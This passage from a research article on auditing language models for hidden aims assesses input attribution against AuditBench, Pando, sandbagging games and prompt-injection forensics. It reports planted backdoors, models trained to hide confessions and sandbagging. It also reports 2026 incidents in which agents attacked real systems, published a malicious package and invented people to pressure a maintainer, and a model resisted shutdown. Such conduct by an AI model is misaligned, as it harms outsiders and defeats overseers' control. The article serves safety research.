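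However, Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing answers that expressed the objective with answers that did not, and anyone who read a few answers from the first group would have noticed the mousse. Suppressing the features they found did stop the behaviour, so their experiment is good evidence that an atlas can isolate the mechanism behind a known behaviour. It doesn't test whether an auditor could find a behaviour she had never seen.

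### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model organism can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, with four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

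They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another model rewrote them to remove the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the target model to imitate the rewritten replies. A second method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and produced models that confessed less.

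The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every audited model with each of 13 sets of tools. The first set was ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool to it.

Three of the added tools elicit text that a model would not produce in a normal conversation. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With *text completion*, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also had a batch version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them all.

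| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools. Another, also a form of steering, pushed the model towards the state it is in when forced to begin a confession. The other three were SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely words.

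The white-box tools clearly helped only on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, the two averages were within a point of each other. On the KTO models, white-box tools did worse than chat, by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Averaged over the four types of model, they made almost no difference. This is partly because honesty steering scored low, which implies that the other four tools averaged roughly 39%.

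Even where the white-box tools helped, black-box tools did better. Text completion in batches succeeded 86.6% of the time on the same models. No tool worked well on the hardest type, the KTO models trained on conversations, or beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws, and the auditor discovered this by chat in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, the auditor succeeded in 8 runs, because it saw features related to AI governance and asked about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch tools. No white-box tool helped the auditor find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling in batches revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the users that the model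 invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the auditor. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the auditor never used the tool. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions did better largely because the helper model did this work for the auditor.

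A noisy tool can also mislead the auditor. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those using chat alone, and half of them tested suspicions taken from Petri, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself.

Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than finding the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, and someone who already knew about the cheating would see that they fit it well. The auditor, however, asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating.

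Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be smaller for a stronger auditor, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Attribution scores would probably have the same problem, since an auditor would still need a hypothesis to explain why a word scored highly.

An auditor's results also depend on what it is given to read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors use Petri to provoke reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Judges scored the target from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the increase, so the auditor had probably learned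 what kind of scenario to set. Giving it an unrelated codebase, meant to make the scenarios realistic, lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, but they ran only 20 conversations in most conditions. They also told the auditor which behaviour to look for. A low score in such an audit may depend on the auditor's instructions as much as on the model.

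### An audit that included input attribution

None of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench included input attribution, so the benchmark is no evidence that the method fails. Attribution might have helped reveal the favouritism towards Anthropic, since scores for a glowing review could have highlighted the company's name in the prompt. But the auditor would first have needed a prompt in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and could then have tested the claim's effect without attribution by removing it and comparing the replies.

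*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. An AI auditor received the model's answers to ten random inputs, sometimes with one tool's output, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second AI then applied that rule to 90 new inputs.

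One tool gave each fact a gradient score. If $e_j$ stands for the embeddings of the words that state fact $j$, and $\ell$ for the model's logits, the score is

$$s_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert$$

This is the size of the gradient without its sign, so it measures how sensitive the answer is to a fact but not in which direction. A second tool, RelP, scores each fact by passing relevance back through the layers. The table shows results for models not trained to explain themselves. The last column uses F1, which is higher when more of the right facts and fewer wrong ones are named.

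| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy on new inputs | Facts identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Input attribution beat the tools that read internal features, contrary to what the field's history might suggest. Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that the logit lens scores varied mostly with which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it, while the RelP scores varied mostly with whether the fact was in the rule.

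The gains in accuracy are small, though, and each figure is uncertain by about two points. A simple program that looked for decision trees consistent with the ten examples reached 77.1% without access to the model's internals. But it was written with the knowledge that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

The scores helped much more with identifying the facts than with identifying the rule. For rules that used four facts, RelP raised F1 on the facts from 34.0% to 56.7%, but raised accuracy on the rule only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Guessing would be right about half the time. As with the AND and OR models, an auditor who knows which facts mattered still doesn't know how the model combines them.

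Results for the harder rules were also unstable. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP auditor five times on the same two models. It recovered a one-fact rule perfectly every time. It never fully recovered a three-fact rule about a car's fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Its answers to that rule were structurally different on most runs, with accuracies from 47% to 87%.

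Some of the Pando models had learned to give false reasons for their decisions, naming facts that the rule didn't use. An auditor that relied on the stated reasons was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 77.6% for one that used the gradient and 78.7% for one that used RelP. Attribution can therefore help an auditor by contradicting a model's stated reasons, but it cannot show that those reasons are a lie.

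Pando suits input attribution unusually well because every input contains all the facts the rule could use, and the auditor knows which output needs explaining. Neither was true of the model that exploited its reward model.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. It worries safety researchers because companies decide on safeguards partly by testing whether a model can do dangerous things. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team train five models and asked a blue team to work out which were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

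In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly classifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. Transcripts were little help because a model trained to imitate a weaker one makes convincing mistakes. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them.

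In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging could use this method without first identifying the sandbaggers.

The blue team could not use gradients in the first phase, which ruled out Integrated Gradients but not LIME or SHAP. Taylor and colleagues list neither LIME nor SHAP among the team's methods. The input would have contained little for attribution to identify, since the absence of a password made a sandbagger fail.

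The three honest models make this a harder test than AuditBench, where every model had a hidden behaviour and the auditor could make ten guesses with no penalty for false accusations. However, only one blue team took part, and five models are far too few to estimate how often its methods would fail.

### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

These experiments are useful only if planted behaviours resemble the aims a model might pick up in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than such aims, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model's representations.

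In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects the detection of hidden behaviours. They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small language models using seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

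The same quirk could be easy to detect inside one model and nearly undetectable inside another that behaved almost identically. Quirks were often harder to detect when they came from altered examples mixed into the normal training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They were generally much harder still to detect when the model had learned them by imitating another model's replies. In most published tests, the experimenters added the behaviour to a finished model, so the success rates of white-box tools in those tests are probably higher than they would be for real faults.

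Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues found that the Pando models had become worse at ordinary conversation and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method that installed the same rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability, so damage may have made this tool look less useful than it is. But in a new set of medical models with planted biases, those with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues therefore offer no simple correction, and they stress that these are only correlations.

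Researchers can also study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd replies to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a function called randomNum(max, min) returns in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

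A second AI then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. This is especially striking because several of the experimenters had helped develop these tools. They didn't test input attribution. They barred tools that alter the prompt, which would rule out LIME and SHAP, because altering it could amount to running the experiment whose result the AI had to predict.

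Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better on planted quirks because these often appear in the activations as concepts that have no place in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. In the function example, the cause was already in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know that it caused the behaviour. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

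I think a hidden aim acquired in training might appear as a stray concept, as the reward-model biases did, or it might be so much a part of how the model handles ordinary requests that nothing looks out of place. The negative result concerns behaviours with a cause in the prompt, so it doesn't rule out these tools finding an aim of the first kind.

In one encouraging case, researchers used an NLA to trace a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka", the seemingly obvious cause, to "champagne". The NLA's descriptions also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English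 speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues object that another AI could have guessed this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and an auditor could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditor's methods. None of these experiments included a model known to have acquired a hidden aim by accident, so it is unclear whether tests with planted behaviours overstate or understate how well auditors would do in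 practice.

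## What input attribution can still do in an audit

When a deployed model does something alarming, investigators usually start with the bad output and the text that led to it. Input attribution is much better suited to this task than to searching for an unknown aim, because investigators already have an output to explain.

An investigator can score each part of the text with SHAP or a similar formula. She can also delete a sentence, reword an instruction or replace a name, then run the model again. She can use either method to investigate which inputs mattered, but only the second shows her how the model answers the changed text.

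Input attribution is easiest to use in an audit when an ordinary predictive model has a fixed list of inputs, some of which it should ignore. If a lender's model receives the applicant's sex, a non-zero score from the interventional version of SHAP shows that the output depends on it, at least for some combination of inputs. A score of zero for one applicant doesn't rule out dependence, because effects can cancel, as they did for XOR. The lender should also change the recorded sex in real applications and rerun the model. Neither check detects a model that infers sex from other columns, such as occupation.

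### Scoring the sentences of a document

Suppose an assistant reads a web page for a user and then emails her contacts to a stranger. The page may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to give the assistant instructions. To find it, an investigator could use the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*. They call the task context attribution: scoring the parts of a context $C$, such as a web page, for their effect on a response $R$ to a query $Q$. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

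$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

ContextCite works in three steps:

1. It splits the context into sentences and makes altered copies of it, keeping or dropping each sentence at random.
2. For each copy, it computes the probability that the model would give the original response, and converts this to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. The weight of a sentence is its score.

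This is close to LIME with sentences as the features. A penalty on the fit, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. If a response depends on only a few sentences, a few dozen copies can be enough to find them, even in a long document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. They delete the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the probability of the response falls. They also check whether the formula correctly ranks new random deletions by how likely the response remains after each one. Many older attribution methods never had such direct tests of their scores.

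However, the method only computes how probable the original response would have been without the planted sentence; it doesn't generate a new response. Without that sentence, the assistant might be very unlikely to write the same email word for word, but still send the contacts in an email with different wording. To find out whether it would, the investigator has to delete the sentence, run the assistant again several times, and read what it does.

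Attribution scores can still find text that an investigator would miss by deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose the web page contains the planted instruction twice, and the assistant sends the contacts 95% of the time if at least one copy is present and 5% if neither is. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so the investigator will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The log-odds of sending the contacts are about 3 with at least one copy and −3 with neither. Over the random deletions, they average 3 when the first copy is present and 0 when it is absent, because the second copy remains half the time. The same is true with the copies swapped, so each gets a weight of 3, ignoring the penalty.

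The formula picks out the right two sentences but gets their joint effect wrong. It predicts that deleting one copy will lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 1.5, but the actual log-odds stay at 3. This is the OR model again, which the investigator can't tell from the scores. The investigator can still use the scores as a shortlist, then delete the sentences separately and together.

### Scoring a model's own reasoning

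Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence in the middle of this reasoning may influence the answer more than anything in the prompt.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use resampling to measure how a sentence the model writes affects its final answer. They let the model continue 100 times after the sentence and compare its final answers with those it reaches when it writes a sentence with a different meaning at that point. For example, if a model cheats on a coding task in 80% of continuations after writing "The test file is editable", and in 20% after writing something else, the sentence raises the rate of cheating by 60 percentage points.

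Just deleting the sentence would be a worse test, because the sentences after it would still contain its consequences. Resampling replaces everything that follows, but it takes a lot of computation, since a long chain of reasoning has hundreds of sentences and each needs its own set of continuations.

Bogdan and colleagues also use two methods that need access to the model's internals. One looks for sentences that receive unusually high attention from all later sentences through particular attention heads. The other blocks attention to one sentence and measures how the tokens of each later sentence change. All three methods provide evidence that a few sentences have an outsized influence, typically those where the model makes a plan or backtracks from an earlier step.

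An investigator can use attribution scores to decide where to read closely. The scores measure how much a sentence affects the answer, not whether the sentence is true or whether the model internally represents it as true. A false excuse can score highly because it can influence everything the model writes after it.

### Rewording instructions to test a motive

An alarming action can have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* bases what it calls model forensics on this premise and gives several examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but further investigation showed that the model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

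Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to disable a shutdown script also looked like self-preservation. But when DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda reworded the prompt in 2025 to give the shutdown priority, Gemini always complied. This was a good test because clearer instructions should stop the resistance if the model was confused by conflicting ones, but a model with a strong drive to keep running should still resist at least some of the time.

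Scores for the words of the original prompt could not have settled this, because the decisive sentence was not in that prompt. The shutdown notice would probably have scored highly under either explanation, since without it there was nothing to resist.

The experiment doesn't rule out every form of self-preservation. A model that weakly prefers to stay on but follows any clear order would also have complied. But such a model is much less worrying than the one people feared.

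### Editing the records of real attacks

In July 2026, investigators had to explain more serious behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise used a simulated network but deliberately gave agents access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused.

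Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar incidents in the company's own tests, where a configuration error had left internet access open. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, which is what the models had generally written in their reasoning. It later withdrew this explanation. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

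To find out what had influenced the models, both organisations edited the records of the runs and let the models continue from the altered text. A model on a long task periodically replaces its record with a summary, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI edited one of these summaries. A simulator supplied the results of the models' actions, so nothing reached the internet.

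| Model and incident | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before |
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5, PyPI package | A reminder of the task's scope just before the action | Stopped 90% of the time, against 0% without it |
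| Mythos 5, PyPI package | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | A record showing that the business was years old | Acted against it 67% of the time, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | A banner forbidding access | Acted against it 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | A note from the operator forbidding access | Left it alone |
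| Mythos 5, attack on the maintainer | 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, attack on the maintainer | The same edits and a section headed "do not attack" | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

In these cases, telling the models what they were allowed to do generally changed their actions more than giving them evidence that their targets were real. One exception was the line stating that the host was live. Another was the behaviour of an unreleased Anthropic model that had broken into other organisations' systems. When Anthropic replayed the point where that model had recognised a real company, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The rate was 0% when the company's name was fictitious and 100% when the researchers started the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

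Attribution scores for the original transcripts would probably not have shown that permission mattered, because attribution can only score text that is in the transcript, and the relevant rules were missing. Anthropic had not specified in any of its prompts which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people.

The investigator also has to choose which output to explain. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, signs of a real internet made it much more likely to say that the target might be real (about 11% of runs without them, 88% with them), but hardly changed its actions. Attribution scores would make this evidence look very important to what the model said and almost irrelevant to what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar split. After about four edits, when asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm real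 people, but it kept attacking when left to its task.

Editing the input can also rule out a suspected cause. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", which an investigator might reasonably blame for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

An instruction's position matters as well as its content. The scope reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, as the model's own activity accumulated after it. Anthropic suspects that this accumulated activity also biased how the models read new evidence. The same buildup may explain why a few runs ignored the "do not attack" section, which was part of a long summary, although AISI did not test this.

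One limit of these experiments is that an edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misdeeds, so the model may continue partly because it has already started. Other models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. Anthropic most trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. However, the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July.

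Tools that read the model's internals played a smaller part. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, a natural language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model had unexpressed doubts.

Neither organisation mentions attribution scores in its account of its methods. The scores could still have saved time, because the PyPI transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions and someone had to decide which passages to edit.

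### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

AISI and Anthropic shared findings while studying the attack on the maintainer. AISI's summary (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October. The two reports largely agree on what went wrong. AISI calls it motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls it biased reasoning, but both mean that Mythos 5 favoured conclusions that allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files too.

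They differ on where this habit came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. Anthropic found no single cause. Its training records contained biased reasoning, but this did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Anthropic's evidence is more direct, because AISI could not see the training data, but Anthropic was also assessing its own work.

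In AISI's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

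The evidence for each explanation concerns different things. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test that did not measure attacks. AISI found that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore says it can't tell which explanation is right. Anthropic is also cautious, because in its own replication the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

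Experiments that vary the input could help show why the newer models behave well. If they do so because they recognise tests, they should attack more often as the scenarios become harder to tell from real work. Attribution might help identify the details that reveal a scenario is a test, but someone would still have to remove those details and run the models again to check.

### Scoring words for their effect on a probe

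Attribution doesn't have to explain the model's output. It can explain any number the model computes, including the reading of a probe. For a linear probe $s = w \cdot h(x) + b$ on the activations $h$, the gradient with respect to an input feature is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = w \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

and Integrated Gradients averages this along the path from the baseline as usual. SHAP and LIME need only the probe's reading on each altered input.

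This mixed use can separate models that ordinary attribution can't. In the earlier example, a user wrongly suggested that the answer was B, and the hint scored 0.6 for a persuaded model, a deceiving one and one that just repeats the user's letter. Now suppose that a perfect probe gives the probability that each model represents B as correct:

| Prompt | Persuaded model | Deceiving model | Repeating model |
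|---|---|---|---|
| Neither question nor hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hint only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question and hint | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **SHAP score of the hint** | **0.6** | **0** | **0.2** |

The hint changes what the persuaded model represents as correct, but only changes what the deceiving model says.

This works almost entirely because of the probe. Its readings for the full prompt, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, distinguish the three models without any attribution. The attribution scores also show which words moved the reading, which is more useful when the prompt is a long transcript than when it is two sentences. Errors in the probe carry over to the scores. If the probe actually detects fiction or role-play, the scores will show which words sound like fiction.

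When a deception probe flags an honest reply, attribution scores for the words may show what triggered it. An investigator can check this by changing those words and running the probe again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this kind of test with rewritten evaluations, though they chose the changes without attribution scores.

### What it takes to persuade people

Finding a dangerous model in an audit achieves little if nobody acts on the finding. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take expensive steps, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a tool for reading internals indicates that an action will have terrible consequences, and not by accident, but people can't see how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that decision-makers would act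 on this evidence, however well supported the tool was. It thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Redwood Research still sees uses for evidence from a model's internals. It can lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or support one interpretation of behaviour already observed. A detector could also help developers test ways of removing the problem it detects, even if it convinced nobody else. But investigators should not search too hard for a damning input, because enough effort can make almost any model look bad.

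By this standard, attribution scores are also weak evidence on their own, because few people outside the field would know what to make of a score of 0.6. But a score points to a piece of text, and anyone can understand how the model responds when that text changes. For example, readers don't need to know about Shapley values to understand that the model left the company alone once the operator told it to.

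The 2026 incidents mostly fit Redwood Research's argument about which evidence convinces people. The attacks were plain enough to prompt changes at both organisations, while the readings from internals remained a supporting detail. But the incidents also show a problem with relying on behaviour, because the evidence that convinces people may be wrong. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is falsely reassuring, and investigators may need internals to find that out.

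### Audit questions and the tests they need

The table covers the main questions an auditor might bring to a model. In most cases, attribution can at best suggest what to test.

| Audit question | What input attribution can say | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which text led to this bad output? | It can give a shortlist of passages. | Delete or reword the passages, separately and together, and sample new outputs. |
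| Does a predictive model use an input it should ignore? | A non-zero interventional SHAP score shows that it does. A zero for one case does not show that it never does. | Change that input in realistic cases, and look for other inputs that stand in for it. |
| Are the model's stated reasons complete? | A high score for something the model did not mention is a reason for doubt. | Change the unmentioned factor and see whether the answer changes. |
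| What would the model do if the input changed? | The gradient covers very small changes. Complete and linear methods can mislead even there. | Make the change and run the model. |
| Is there a trojan with an unknown trigger? | Very little, unless the trigger is already in the text. | Synthesise possible triggers, search the training data, or test internal units. |
| Which algorithm does the model run? | Implementation-invariant scores can rule out only what the outputs rule out. | Measure and patch activations. |
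| What goal does its behaviour serve? | It can suggest a hypothesis. | Create situations in which rival goals require different actions. |
| Is a false answer a lie or an error? | It can show that something, such as a user's hint, affected the answer. | Look for evidence of what the model represents as true, in its activations and in other tasks. |
| Why did a probe raise an alarm? | It can show which words moved the reading. | Change those words, and check the probe on cases with known answers. |
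| Does the model behave well only in tests? | Scores for a probe of test awareness can point to the details that give the test away. | Remove those details, or suppress the awareness in the activations, and compare behaviour. |
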